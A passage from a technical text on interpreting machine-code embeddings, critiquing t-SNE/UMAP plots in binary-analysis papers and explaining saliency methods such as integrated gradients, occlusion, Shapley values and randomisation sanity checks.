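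Unlike t-SNE, UMAP does not make the similarities of all pairs add up to 1, which saves a lot of computation. The minimum distance setting controls how tightly points can pack, so the density of a UMAP cluster is partly the user's choice. Subtracting ρ_i also removes information, because adding the same amount to every distance leaves all the weights unchanged.

### What a reader can take from a plot

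Both methods are designed to keep near neighbours together, so a t-SNE or UMAP plot can usually show only which points are near each other. Cluster size means little in t-SNE because σ_i adapts to each point's surroundings, which makes dense and sparse groups look alike. The distance between two clusters also means little, because far-apart points have practically zero similarity in the original space. With σ = 1, a point at distance 5 has a similarity of about 0.000004 before normalisation, and at distance 50 the similarity is negligible. The calculation therefore hardly distinguishes a fairly distant cluster from an extremely distant one, and the clusters' positions depend a lot on the starting layout.

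Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) demonstrated these effects with artificial data in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*. t-SNE plotted two groups at about the same size, although one was ten times as spread out as the other. They also tested three groups of 50 points, with one pair of groups five times as far apart as another. A perplexity of 50 showed this spacing fairly well, but with 200 points per group, no perplexity they tried showed it well. Finally, they plotted 500 random points from a single 100-dimensional cloud with no groups in it. At a perplexity of 2, the plot appeared to contain dramatic clusters, because each point has only about two effective neighbors at that setting and pairs and triples that are close by chance form clumps.

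Biologists routinely use t-SNE and UMAP to display the gene activity of thousands of single cells, and they have argued about these methods too. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics* (2023), Chari and Pachter reported that the plots heavily distort distances, neighbourhoods and clusters. They forced the cells into the outline of an elephant and argued that the usual plots are about as arbitrary. Lause, Berens and Kobak replied in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room* (2024) that this comparison relied on unsuitable measures. They accepted that t-SNE and UMAP do not preserve distances, but found that both methods keep neighbours and cell types together much better than the elephant plot does.

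These positions are more compatible than they sound. In a plot of 472 points, a random layout would keep about 2% of each point's ten nearest neighbours. A layout that kept 30% (an invented figure) would be far from arbitrary, but most of the neighbours a reader saw in it would still be false. The reply convincingly defends using t-SNE to find candidate groups that someone then checks in the original data, but it doesn't support relying on the plot alone as evidence.

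### Whether t-SNE exaggerates clusters

Until recently, theoretical work on t-SNE covered only whether clustered data produce clustered plots, not whether clustered plots imply clustered data. *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* (2026) describes the main results. Linderman and Steinerberger proved that during early exaggeration the plotted clusters shrink exponentially, down to a limit that depends on how well separated the data are. They had only a heuristic argument that different clusters end up in different places. Their proof, like the others in this literature, assumes that the exaggeration factor grows in proportion to the number of points, whereas users leave it at 12.

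Bergam and colleagues asked the opposite question, whether clusters in the plot mean that the data has clusters. Their answer depends on the fact that adding the same constant C to every squared distance doesn't change the probabilities in step 1. Each exponential is multiplied by exp(−C / 2σ²), which cancels between the top and bottom of the fraction. In the example above, the distances were 1, 2 and 3, with squares 1, 4 and 9. Adding 100 to each square gives 101, 104 and 109, so the distances become 10.05, 10.20 and 10.44. The farthest point was three times as far away as the nearest and is now only 4% farther, but t-SNE produces the same plot.

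They measured the strength of clusters with the silhouette score. If a is a point's average distance to the rest of its own cluster and b its average distance to the nearest other cluster, its score is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

The silhouette score is 0.67 when a = 1 and b = 3, but 0.04 with the shifted values of 10.05 and 10.44. Bergam and colleagues proved that for any dataset with clusters, there is an impostor dataset with exactly the same possible t-SNE plots at every perplexity but an arbitrarily small fraction of the silhouette score. They built an impostor for a real dataset of 2,638 cells, and the two datasets' t-SNE plots were hard to tell apart. In a second experiment, they changed the squared distances between 200 equidistant points by at most 1%, and t-SNE produced very different plots depending on the changes.

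So t-SNE can make very weak clusters look strong. But the impostor dataset keeps the original order of neighbours, so each point has the same nearest neighbour, only by a smaller margin. The theorem therefore casts doubt on how strong the clusters in a plot are, but not on which points are near each other. t-SNE ignores any constant added to every squared distance. This can also help, because independent noise in many dimensions adds nearly the same amount to each squared distance. When Bergam and colleagues spread two groups over 250 to 4,000 dimensions, the distances became nearly equal, but the plot still correctly showed two groups.

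The experiments with added points are more worrying for anyone who plots embeddings. One experiment used 400 points in 2,000 dimensions, in two groups that t-SNE separated cleanly. When one point was added at the overall average, it became the nearest neighbour of most of the others, and the two clusters disappeared from the t-SNE plot, while PCA still showed them. On 2,225 news articles in five topics, adding 220 such points could halve the plot's silhouette score. An instruction embedding may contain similar points naturally, because many training programs start vectors near zero, and the vectors of instructions that occur only a few times stay there, close to the middle of the space.

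Outliers have the opposite problem, because t-SNE pulls them toward other points. Each point's neighbor probabilities add up to 1 however isolated it is, so t-SNE has to place it near other points. In a sample of 5,050 financial transactions, 50 of them fraudulent, PCA kept most of the frauds separate from the other transactions, while t-SNE mixed them together. UMAP shares some of these faults. It produced nearly the same picture for the cells and their impostor and was just as unstable on near-equidistant points, though adding a single point disrupted its plot less.

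The EKLAVYA paper by Chua and colleagues introduces t-SNE as a method that captures both local and global structure. The claim about local structure is reasonable if someone checks it on the plot in question, but the claim about global structure is wrong in general. Although t-SNE often shows that well-separated groups exist, it doesn't reliably show how far apart they are, how spread out each one is or whether a point lies far outside all of them.

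### Plots of machine code

For their own plot, Chua and colleagues took a random 1,000 instructions and used t-SNE on the 472 that were `mov` instructions. They enlarged some of the clusters as evidence that similar instructions lie together. The random sample was a good choice, but plotting only `mov` instructions was less good, because the plot can't show whether they separate from other instructions, and any two of them look somewhat alike to a reader. They also chose which clusters to enlarge after seeing the plot. For a fair comparison, they could have mixed those clusters with random groups of `mov` instructions and asked an expert who didn't know which were which to pick out the real clusters.

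*Unsupervised Features Extraction for Binary Similarity Using Graph Embedding Neural Networks* (Baldoni, Di Luna and colleagues, 2018) includes a similar plot for ARM code, with a more definite result. Loads from memory into r0, r1, r2 and r3 formed four separate clusters, and copies between registers formed a fifth. On 32-bit ARM these four registers carry a function's first arguments, so the grouping would matter to an expert on calling conventions. However, skip-gram training could produce it just because compilers load the registers one after another before a call. The paper includes no plot of random vectors for comparison and no count of the `mov` instructions that fell outside the marked clusters.

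Zuo and colleagues plotted all their x86 and ARM instructions in three dimensions. The two families separated completely, and they concluded that the processor family is the most significant influence on the code. The plot can't support this, because they trained the two embeddings separately, and distances between separately trained embeddings are largely accidental. They didn't plot two x86 embeddings trained from different random starts, which would probably separate as well even though the code is the same.

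Redmond and colleagues in effect confirmed the problem. They pointed out that the earlier embeddings lay in different vector spaces, and with joint training they found that the two families overlapped in a plot that they described but didn't print. The plot they did print shows five randomly picked x86 instructions and five ARM counterparts that they chose themselves. Most pairs lie close together. With ten points, the perplexity can't exceed nine, which leaves little choice of neighbourhood size. Without needing a plot, they could have reported how often an x86 instruction's nearest neighbour among all ARM instructions is its counterpart.

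Other plots show whole functions. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Network-based Graph Embedding for Cross-Platform Binary Code Similarity Detection*, presented Gemini, a network that gives similar vectors to functions compiled from the same source. They picked five source functions at random and plotted versions compiled for x86, MIPS and ARM at different optimisation levels. The versions of each function formed a tight group far from the other four groups. They concluded that the embedding preserves the source function's identity across processors, compilers and optimisation levels. But the training and testing data they describe came only from GCC 5.4, so it is unclear how many compilers the plot covers.

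Training had rewarded the network for this grouping, and Xu and colleagues did not state whether the five functions were in the training set. If they were, the plot could show memorisation. Five random functions are also easy to tell apart. Gemini's input is a set of simple counts for each block of code, such as the number of instructions and calls, and five functions may well differ enough in size for the raw counts to separate them. Plotting those counts, or the output of an untrained Gemini, would have shown whether the grouping depended on training. The paper's own test on 26,265 pairs of functions unseen in training is much better evidence. In that test, similar pairs ranked above dissimilar ones 97.1% of the time.

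Baldoni and colleagues looked for a grouping they had not trained their network to produce. They took 410 source functions, labelled by hand as encryption, sorting, string handling or statistics, and compiled them with clang and GCC at levels O0 to O3, which gave 2,716 compiled functions after duplicates were removed. They had trained the network only to match versions of the same source function, using code from the encryption library OpenSSL, but the t-SNE plot separated the four types quite clearly.

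Each source function contributes between six and seven points on average, and training rewarded the network for keeping those points together, so the plot contains far fewer independent observations than it appears to. Encryption code may also stand out because it is long or uses many bitwise operations. The most interesting detail is a small cluster of versions of `gadd`, an encryption helper function, because the cluster includes separately written implementations as well as different compilations of the same one. The researchers tried random instruction vectors, which lowered the AUC of their best network from 0.956 to 0.881, but they did not repeat the plot with them, so we don't know how much of the separation requires learned instruction vectors.

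In the kTrans paper, Zhu and colleagues used t-SNE to compare instruction embeddings from word2vec, PalmTree and kTrans, sampling 30 instructions from each of eight common classes. The kTrans plot had the clearest boundaries between classes. PalmTree mixed data movement with comparisons and with operations on a single value, and word2vec mixed ordinary moves with conditional ones. The sample leaves out rare instructions, which are the hardest to embed. kTrans also takes the type of each opcode as an input, so even an untrained copy might show eight neat groups.

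It's also unclear whether the mixing is a fault. Conditional moves and ordinary moves both move data, so an embedding may put them together because they do similar things. t-SNE also sometimes hides clusters that exist. Bergam and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Yang, Chen and Corander in which t-SNE failed to show the clusters in several real datasets, even after reasonable tuning. Three single plots, each with its own chance artifacts, are a poor basis for ranking three embeddings.

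### A procedure for projections

Most of these gaps are cheap to fill. For a plot of instruction or function embeddings, a researcher can proceed as follows:

1. **Fix the sample and the colours first.** Draw the items at random from a stated population, write down which groups should appear, and report how many items fall outside them. Any enlarged region should come with the full plot and a rule for choosing it.
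2. **Measure the groups in the original space.** For each item, find its ten nearest neighbours among the full vectors and calculate the share with the same label. Compare this with the share after shuffling the labels. The silhouette score adds how strong the separation is, which t-SNE can't show.
3. **Measure what the plot kept.** If N(i) is the set of the k nearest neighbours of item i in the original space and M(i) is the set on the plot, the neighbour agreement is the average of |N(i) ∩ M(i)| / k. Random layouts score about k / (n − 1).
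4. **Vary the settings.** Use several perplexities, for example 5, 30 and 100, and several random starting layouts. Many programs start from PCA by default, in which case changing the seed changes little and the stability is only apparent.
5. **Plot the untrained control** with the same items and settings, and put it beside the trained one.
6. **Colour the same layout by nuisance variables**, such as compiler, optimisation level, instruction length and frequency in the training code.

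Neighbour agreement treats all false neighbours alike, whether they were eleventh in the original ranking or four hundredth. Trustworthiness, a related measure, weights them by how wrong they are:

T = 1 − 2 / (nk(2n − 3k − 1)) × Σ_i Σ_j (r(i, j) − k)

The inner sum runs over the items j that are among the k nearest to i on the plot but not in the original space, and r(i, j) is the rank of j among the original neighbours of i. A value of 1 means the plot has no false neighbours. A plot with low agreement but high trustworthiness places each item in roughly the right region, so it can be used to spot groups but not to support claims about individual pairs.

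The right untrained control depends on how the embedding builds its vectors. If each whole instruction has its own vector, as in EKLAVYA, random vectors should show no meaningful groups. If an instruction's vector is an average over its opcode and operands, as in Zhu and colleagues' version of word2vec, t-SNE will tend to cluster instructions with the same opcode even when the opcode and operand vectors are random. In that case, only clearer grouping than the random vectors produce is evidence that training helped.

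Nuisance variables can produce convincing clusters too. If the vectors for rare instructions stay near their starting point during training, they lie close together regardless of what the instructions do, and t-SNE may draw them as a group. A reader who finds several unusual `mov` instructions in that group might think they are there because their meanings are related. Colouring the points by frequency would reveal the mistake. For function embeddings, the number of instructions is the first variable to check, because encryption routines, sorting routines and string helpers tend to differ in length. When a nuisance variable and the intended label both match the clusters, the researcher can compare only items with similar values of the nuisance variable, such as functions of 50 to 60 instructions from one compiler, and recalculate the neighbour shares.

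## Computing saliency scores for a sequence of instructions

Saliency scores are meant to show which instructions affect the prediction for a particular function, whereas analogy tests and projections describe how an embedding arranges instructions. Different methods of computing saliency scores can rank the same instructions differently because they measure different kinds of effect.

### The gradient as local sensitivity

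Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear model, in which the score of a class is w · x + b and the size of each weight shows how much the corresponding pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but close to a given image x_0 a linear function approximates it:

S(x) ≈ S(x_0) + w · (x − x_0), with w = ∂S/∂x at x_0

Each entry of the gradient w is the rate at which the class score S changes when one input value changes slightly and the others stay fixed. One backward pass computes every entry. A colour pixel has three input values and therefore three entries in w, so Simonyan and colleagues used the largest absolute value among those entries as the pixel's saliency.

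They explained one class at a time, using its raw score before the network's last step converts scores into probabilities. A class's probability can also rise because the scores of other classes fall. They had found this unhelpful when generating typical images of a class.

### EKLAVYA's formula

Chua and colleagues adapted the gradient to machine code. Each instruction enters EKLAVYA as 256 numbers, and the calculation reduces their derivatives to one score:

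1. Run the function through the network and take the outputs y_1, …, y_n of the penultimate layer, which the last step turns into a prediction.
2. For each instruction t, compute the derivative of every output with respect to each of the instruction's 256 numbers x_t,1, …, x_t,256.
3. Add up the derivatives over the outputs: s_t,d = Σ_k ∂y_k / ∂x_t,d.
4. Take the L2 norm, |s_t| = √(Σ_d s_t,d²).
5. Divide by the largest norm in the function.

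Here is the calculation for three instructions, with two outputs, two-dimensional embeddings and invented derivatives:

| Instruction | Derivatives of y_1 | Derivatives of y_2 | Sum | Norm | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `add %rdx,%rax` | (2, 1) | (1, 3) | (3, 4) | 5 | 1.0 |
| `mov $10,%rcx` | (3, −2) | (−3, 2) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.0 |
| `ret` | (0.5, 0) | (0.1, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 0.2 |

The `mov` scores 0 even though both outputs are more sensitive to it than to the other instructions. Its effects on the two outputs are opposite, so they cancel in step 3, just as the derivatives of y_1 = 3x and y_2 = −3x sum to zero. If y_1 and y_2 are the scores for "two arguments" and "three arguments", the choice between them depends on y_2 − y_1. The derivatives of this difference have norms of 2.2 for the `add`, 7.2 for the `mov` and 0.9 for the `ret`, so the `mov` affects the choice most.

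The usual last step, called softmax, makes the problem worse. It turns the scores into probabilities by

P_k = exp(y_k) / Σ_j exp(y_j)

If the penultimate layer holds one score per class, the summed derivative measures only the part of the change that cannot affect the prediction. Adding the same amount to every class score changes their sum but none of the probabilities, while raising one score and lowering another by the same amount changes the probabilities but not the sum. If the layer holds intermediate values instead, the sum ignores the weights the last layer gives them, some of which are negative. An instruction with large derivatives will often have a large sum too, so the map is probably still of some use, but a reader can't tell which class a high saliency score concerns.

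The norm in step 4 discards the sign, so it doesn't show whether an instruction raises or lowers the score for three arguments. The absolute values that Simonyan and colleagues use have the same drawback.

Step 5 gives the instruction with the largest norm a score of 1, unless every norm is zero. Norms of 5 and 1 therefore produce the same map as norms of 0.005 and 0.001, and the map can look just as vivid when the network's output barely depends on a function's code as when it depends on it strongly. Scores from different functions also aren't comparable. Publishing the undivided norms would solve both problems.

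A gradient also describes the effect of an infinitesimal step in embedding space, but no other real instruction is that close to `add %rdx,%rax`. If the vectors were random and of length 1, the other instructions would be about 1.4 away. When an instruction with vector v is replaced by one with vector v′, the estimated change in the network's output is g · (v′ − v), where g is the gradient at v. This estimate is reliable only if the output changes almost linearly between v and v′.

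### Flat regions and integrated gradients

The gradient can be zero even for an input that determined the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrated this with

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays at 1 from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although f would be 0 if x were 0. The gates in EKLAVYA's recurrent layers flatten out in a similar way. The derivative of a gate with value z with respect to its own input is z(1 − z), which is 0.25 at z = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at z = 0.99. An instruction that pushes a gate almost fully open can therefore get a low score because its effect was so decisive.

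Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the input value. For an instruction with vector x_t, the score is

Σ_d x_t,d × ∂f/∂x_t,d

where f is now a single output, such as the score for three arguments. The result has a sign. In the example above, if the vector of `add %rdx,%rax` is (2, −1), its score for y_2 is 2 × 1 + (−1) × 3 = −1. For a linear model, these scores are the exact contributions measured from an all-zero input. In the flat example the method still fails, because 2 × 0 = 0.

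Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, requires a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of information. It averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the real input and multiplies by the distance covered:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

With a baseline of 0, the path in the example runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so the average is 0.5 and the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1. This equals f(2) − f(0). The attributions always add up to the output for the input minus the output for the baseline, a property called completeness.

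In practice, a program averages the gradient at evenly spaced points. In the example, the points 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0 give 2 × 2/5 = 0.8, and 25 points give 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to come within 5% of the integral, but they needed 100 to 1,000 for a recurrent translation network, which is closer to EKLAVYA's design. They advised checking that the attributions add up to the difference between the network's outputs for the input and the baseline, and using more points if they don't. For code, an instruction's score should be the sum of its 256 attributions rather than their norm, because norms would not add up to that difference.

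"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" proves that among methods that integrate gradients along a single path, only the one that uses a straight line always treats interchangeable inputs alike. Such guarantees cover how the method divides the total among the inputs, but they don't help with choosing the baseline that determines the total.

### A baseline for discrete inputs

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, shows the effect of the baseline with f = x_1 × x_2 at the point (1, 1). From the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients give each input 1/2. From (1, 0), they give x_1 nothing and x_2 the full 1. In machine code, x_1 could be 1 if a function reads rdx, x_2 could be 1 if nothing wrote to rdx beforehand, and f could indicate an argument in rdx. With the first baseline, the read and the missing write share the credit equally. With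 the second, the read is already part of the baseline, so the missing write gets all the credit. Both results are correct, but they explain the change in f from different starting points.

A black picture is a common baseline for images, but even there the choice of baseline affects the results a lot. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, a 2026 comparison of attribution methods, tested integrated gradients on a benchmark of 500 photographs. The method scored 0.156 with a black baseline, 0.272 with an average-coloured one and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photograph (higher is better).

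Sundararajan and colleagues used an all-zero embedding as the baseline for text. They acknowledged that it is not a valid text input, but argued that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so zero is a natural way to represent a word with no importance. This argument is weaker for instruction embeddings, because rare instructions may have short vectors too. Since the method multiplies by x_i − x′_i, the difference between the input and the baseline, a rare instruction near zero gets a low score even if the output is very sensitive to it.

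Other baselines depend on how the network was trained. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses the embedding of a mask marker, because its model was trained to predict hidden words at every position and so learned to treat the marker as missing information. Language models that only predict the next word have no such marker. *BiPETE* (2025), a network that processes sequences of medical codes, uses padding, the filler that brings short sequences up to a fixed length, and keeps each record's timing information in the baseline. Padding is also an option for code, but a network trained with padding only before or after a function has had no training on padding between two instructions.

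The evidence on integrated gradients in language models is mixed. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reports that they perform poorly with a zero baseline. In its example, the method gave far too much credit to the early words, which obscured the decisive word "Columbia", and took about 20 times as much computation as the paper's own method. *GrAInS* (2025) found integrated gradients the most reliable of the gradient methods it tried, which included plain gradients and gradients averaged over noisy copies of the input. The two papers used the scores for different purposes and compared them with different alternatives, so neither result settles how well integrated gradients would work on machine code.

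One can also average the attributions over many baselines drawn from real data. *FRInGe* (2026) describes this as more stable because no single baseline dominates. For code, the baselines could be other functions of similar length. Each baseline would then be a real program, but the points on the path between two programs would not.

### Occlusion

Occlusion covers part of the input and measures how the output changes, so it needs no gradients or intermediate points. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used it to test whether an image classifier was finding the object or relying on its surroundings. They moved a grey square across each picture and recorded the probability of the correct class at every position. In one example, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face. If the face was covered but a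 ball in the picture remained visible, the network predicted "tennis ball".

The score of instruction t is

f(x) − f(x with t replaced)

In the flat example, replacing x = 2 with 0 gives 1 − 0 = 1, so occlusion works in flat regions. Occlusion requires one extra run of the network for each instruction. The hard part is choosing what to replace the instruction with.

Deletion seems the simplest choice, but it can change the right answer in unexpected ways. Consider the six-instruction function from the explanation of how an expert counts arguments. Suppose that, instead of a network, a script applies the read-before-write rule and outputs 1 if the count is three and 0 otherwise:

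| Deleted instruction | Count after deletion | Occlusion score |
|---|---|---|
| `mov %rdi,%rax` | 3 | 0 |
| `imul %rsi,%rax` | 3 | 0 |
| `add %rdx,%rax` | 2 | 1 |
| `mov $10,%rcx` | 4 | 1 |
| `imul %rcx,%rax` | 3 | 0 |
| `ret` | 3 | 0 |

The reads of rdi and rsi score 0 because the last argument register alone determines the count. The `mov $10,%rcx` scores 1 because removing it would make the function read rcx before writing to it, and so appear to take a fourth argument. The map describes the script accurately, though a reader who expects the three argument reads to stand out would think it was wrong.

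Deletion can also leave an impossible program. If a function loses a `push` but keeps the matching `pop`, it will take its return address from the wrong place on the stack. Compilers don't produce such functions, so the network has had no training on them. The alternatives have drawbacks too:

- **A zero vector** keeps the other instructions in place but corresponds to no instruction. It also differs from deletion, since a recurrent network still updates its summary when it receives zeros.
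- **A `nop`**, the instruction that does nothing, is real and keeps the positions intact. But compilers use it mainly to align code, so the network may associate it with particular places, and a missing `push` is still missing.
- **A mask marker** suits networks that trained with masks.
- **A sample of plausible instructions** for that position, with the outputs averaged, stays closest to real code. It requires a second model to propose the instructions, and that model may be wrong.

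Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) explained why unfamiliar inputs distort the scores in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. Suppose a network learns to classify single words as positive or negative, and we measure a word's importance by replacing it with a mask marker. The network never saw the marker during this training, so its output for the marker depends largely on its random starting weights and the training settings. The importance score for "terrible" then depends partly on the random seed, whereas people expect it to reflect what the network learned from data.

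A more common objection is that nobody can tell whether the output fell because information was missing or because the input was strange. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, raise this as a general problem with removing features. Hase and colleagues found the objection unconvincing for a single trained network, since the replacement did cause the change in output. Their own argument seems stronger because it shows a flaw in the score even when the cause of the change is clear.

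Their remedy is to train on incomplete inputs as well, by adding a second copy of every training example with the same label but only 5% to 50% of its words, chosen at random. Average accuracy on six text datasets fell by just 0.7 points, and the networks became much more robust to missing words. This is a good option for someone building a new function-signature network, but not for someone who has to explain an existing one, because retraining produces a different network.

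### Shapley values

Occlusion removes one instruction while all the others remain, so it misses redundant evidence. If a function reads rdx twice before writing to it, deleting either read leaves the other, and both can score 0. Shapley values, which come from a 1953 method for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game, account for this by adding instructions in every possible order and averaging the change that each one makes:

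φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here d is the number of instructions, S ranges over all sets of instructions other than i, and v(S) is the output when only the instructions in S are present. The factor in front is the probability that exactly the instructions in S come before i in a random order. Of the two redundant reads, whichever comes first produces the full change in output. Each comes first half the time, so each gets a score of 1/2.

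For the counting script, only three instructions affect the output, so it is enough to consider their six possible orders. `add %rdx,%rax` changes the output from 0 to 1 in five of them, so it gets 5/6. `mov $10,%rcx` gets 2/6 because it matters only if the other two are already present. `imul %rcx,%rax` gets −1/6 because in one order it is inserted after the `add` but before the `mov`, which makes rcx look like a fourth argument and lowers the output from 1 to 0. The scores add up to 1, as completeness requires, whereas the occlusion scores add up to 2.

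Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, grouped several earlier methods into one class and showed that only one solution in the class, the Shapley value, has a certain set of desirable properties. Their name for the framework, SHAP, is now common. The result doesn't specify what v(S) means when some instructions are absent. One choice is to fill the gaps from a baseline, which produces even stranger programs than occlusion does. Another is to average the output over real functions that contain the instructions in S. Sarpong and Commey note that the two choices agree in general only if the features are independent, and instructions that come in pairs, such as `push` and `pop`, aren't.

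Shapley values can also differ from integrated gradients when both use the same baseline. For min(x_1, x_2) at the point (1, 3) with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients give all the credit to x_1, which is the smaller value throughout the path, while Shapley values give each input 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues, who gave this example, considered the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

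Calculating Shapley values exactly for d instructions takes 2^d model outputs, which is about a billion for a function of 30 instructions. Most tools therefore sample random orders of the instructions, and using four times as many orders halves the typical error. Grouping the inputs also reduces the number of outputs needed. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) computes Shapley values for meaningful parts of a programming request, such as the task description or a constraint, because developers don't reason one word fragment at a time. In machine code, a group could be a basic block or all the instructions that use rdx. With six groups, an exact calculation takes 64 outputs.

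### Choosing a method for code

Sarpong and Commey cite a study of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that a disagreement between methods is informative about the network only if the methods share a baseline and a definition of absence. Results from the counting script support this. Occlusion gives `mov $10,%rcx` as high a score as `add %rdx,%rax`, while Shapley values give it a much lower one. Both scores are correct, even though every step of the program is known.

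Their proposed checklist therefore asks researchers to report the choices behind a map:

- the network and the exact output that the scores explain
- what counts as one feature, and any norm, scaling or cut-off applied before display
- the baseline, and what replaces an absent feature
- the path or sampling scheme, the number of steps or samples, and the random seeds
- which mathematical guarantees hold, and which known failures could apply
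- at least one check that the scores depend on the trained weights or labels, and measures of their faithfulness and stability

For EKLAVYA's maps, the second item would include the norm and the division by the maximum.

For argument counts, a sensible output to explain is the score of the predicted count minus the score of the runner-up. With softmax, this difference is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so it captures evidence against "four" as well as evidence for "three". The method then depends on the question:

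- **Would the prediction survive without this evidence?** Use occlusion, removing single instructions and also groups such as all the reads of one register, so that redundant reads don't hide each other. Try at least two replacements, for example `nop` and a sample of plausible instructions.
- **How does the evidence add up to the prediction?** Use integrated gradients if the network's gradients are available, with a completeness check and several baselines. With access to the outputs only, use Shapley values over groups.
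- **Which of 500 instructions before a call deserve a closer look?** A plain gradient for the chosen output is cheap enough to run on everything. A low score shouldn't rule an instruction out, because of the flat regions.

If an instruction's rank depends heavily on the baseline or the replacement, the report should give the range of ranks.

An expert's list of the instructions that reveal arguments is the wrong standard for judging occlusion scores. Even though the counting script follows a perfect rule, occlusion gives two of the three argument reads a score of 0. A researcher can instead run the same occlusion or Shapley procedure on the script, with the same replacements, and compare the resulting map with the network's. This doesn't work directly for gradient methods, because a script that returns a whole number has no useful gradient.

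## Testing whether a saliency map reflects the network

Gradients, integrated gradients, occlusion and Shapley values all produce a map for any network, and the map can look sensible even if the network's weights are random. A map therefore needs two kinds of test. Randomisation tests check whether the map depends on what the network learned, and removal tests check whether the instructions the map ranks highly affect the output. Randomisation tests take little compute, so it makes sense to run them first.

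### Randomising the weights and the labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed a parameter test and a data test. The parameter test compares two maps of the same input, one from the trained network and one from a copy with random weights. In the cascading design, the researcher randomises the output layer, then the layer below it as well, and so on down to the input, computing a new map at every stage. In the layer-by-layer design, the researcher randomises one layer at a time and keeps the rest trained, which shows how much the map depends on that layer. For EKLAVYA, a cascade would have five stages: the final step, the three recurrent layers and the instruction embeddings.

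The data test trains the same architecture on the training data with its labels shuffled. Adebayo and colleagues trained until accuracy on the shuffled training set passed 95%, though the network did no better than guessing on new inputs. If a method gives this network the same maps as the properly trained one, the maps can't explain how inputs relate to labels. For EKLAVYA, the test would shuffle the argument counts among the training functions.

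They measured the similarity of two maps in four ways. Two were Spearman rank correlations, one on the scores as they stand and one on their absolute values. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the maps patch by patch. The last measure correlates histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which record the directions of local edges. A column of instructions has no patches or edges, so only the rank correlations carry over to code. For n instructions without ties,

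ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d_i² / (n(n² − 1))

where d_i is the difference between instruction i's ranks in the two maps. Suppose four instructions score 0.8, −0.6, 0.4 and −0.2 with the trained network and 0.7, 0.5, −0.3 and −0.1 with the randomised one. By absolute value, both maps rank the instructions in the same order, so ρ = 1. With the signs, the rank differences are 0, 2, 2 and 0, and ρ = 1 − 48/60 = 0.2.

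Plain gradients changed when the weights were randomised, and so did Grad-CAM, which builds its map from the last convolutional layer. Guided Backprop, which computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network, hardly changed however many layers were random, and neither did its combination with Grad-CAM. For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the result depended heavily on whether the scores were signed or absolute. The signed correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, but the absolute correlation stayed high. In one photograph, the outline of the bird was still visible after several blocks were randomised.

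Both methods multiply by the input, which randomising the weights does not change. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the background pixels are zero, so they score zero whatever the weights are, and the map still looks like a digit.

An edge detector also shows that a map can look convincing without reflecting the network. It marks abrupt changes in brightness using a fixed formula, with no access to any network, yet Adebayo and colleagues found its output strikingly similar to some saliency maps, especially those from Guided Backprop. Objects have outlines, so a map of outlines seems to show that the network found the object. The counterpart for machine code would be a script that highlights every instruction naming an argument register, whose output an expert would find convincing as an explanation of any network.

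EKLAVYA's saliency scores have no sign, so they allow only the absolute comparison, not the signed one that partly supported integrated gradients.

### What a failed test can mean

A saliency map can be the same for a trained and an untrained network because the method ignores the weights, or because the correct map is the same for both. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the original tasks don't distinguish between these explanations. For example, a handwritten digit is the only object in its picture, so an untrained network may respond to it too, and even a perfect method could highlight the digit for both networks.

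They therefore designed tasks for which the correct map should change. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. Guided Backprop's map for this network differed clearly from its map for a random network. In another, they added a rectangle or a circle to some pictures and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the added shape. Guided Backprop and the plain gradient both highlighted the right object for each network. Both methods also highlighted the right object in pairs of photographs, such as an espresso beside a baboon, where only one photograph determined the label.

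Their evidence is mainly example maps, and the original difficulty remains, since a map that stays the same on ordinary photographs doesn't help debug a network that classifies ordinary photographs. But it does show that failure on one task isn't enough to reject a method in general. One could build a similar task for code by joining two functions into one sequence and training one network to count the first function's arguments and another to count the second's. The high scores should then fall in the first half of the sequence for the first network and in the second half for the other.

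In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) set out to explain why Guided Backprop looked bad under randomisation but clearly beat plain gradients and integrated gradients in another test. In that test, the researchers covered the highest-scoring regions of photographs and recorded the drop in output. They traced the contradiction to the similarity measure and the order of randomisation.

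The measure is flawed because it gives random noise the best score. SSIM includes the covariance of the two maps, and a map of random numbers has a covariance of about zero with any other map. Rank correlation has the same weakness, because a method that ignored the network and returned random scores would average ρ = 0, a perfect result. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, which probably helped them pass.

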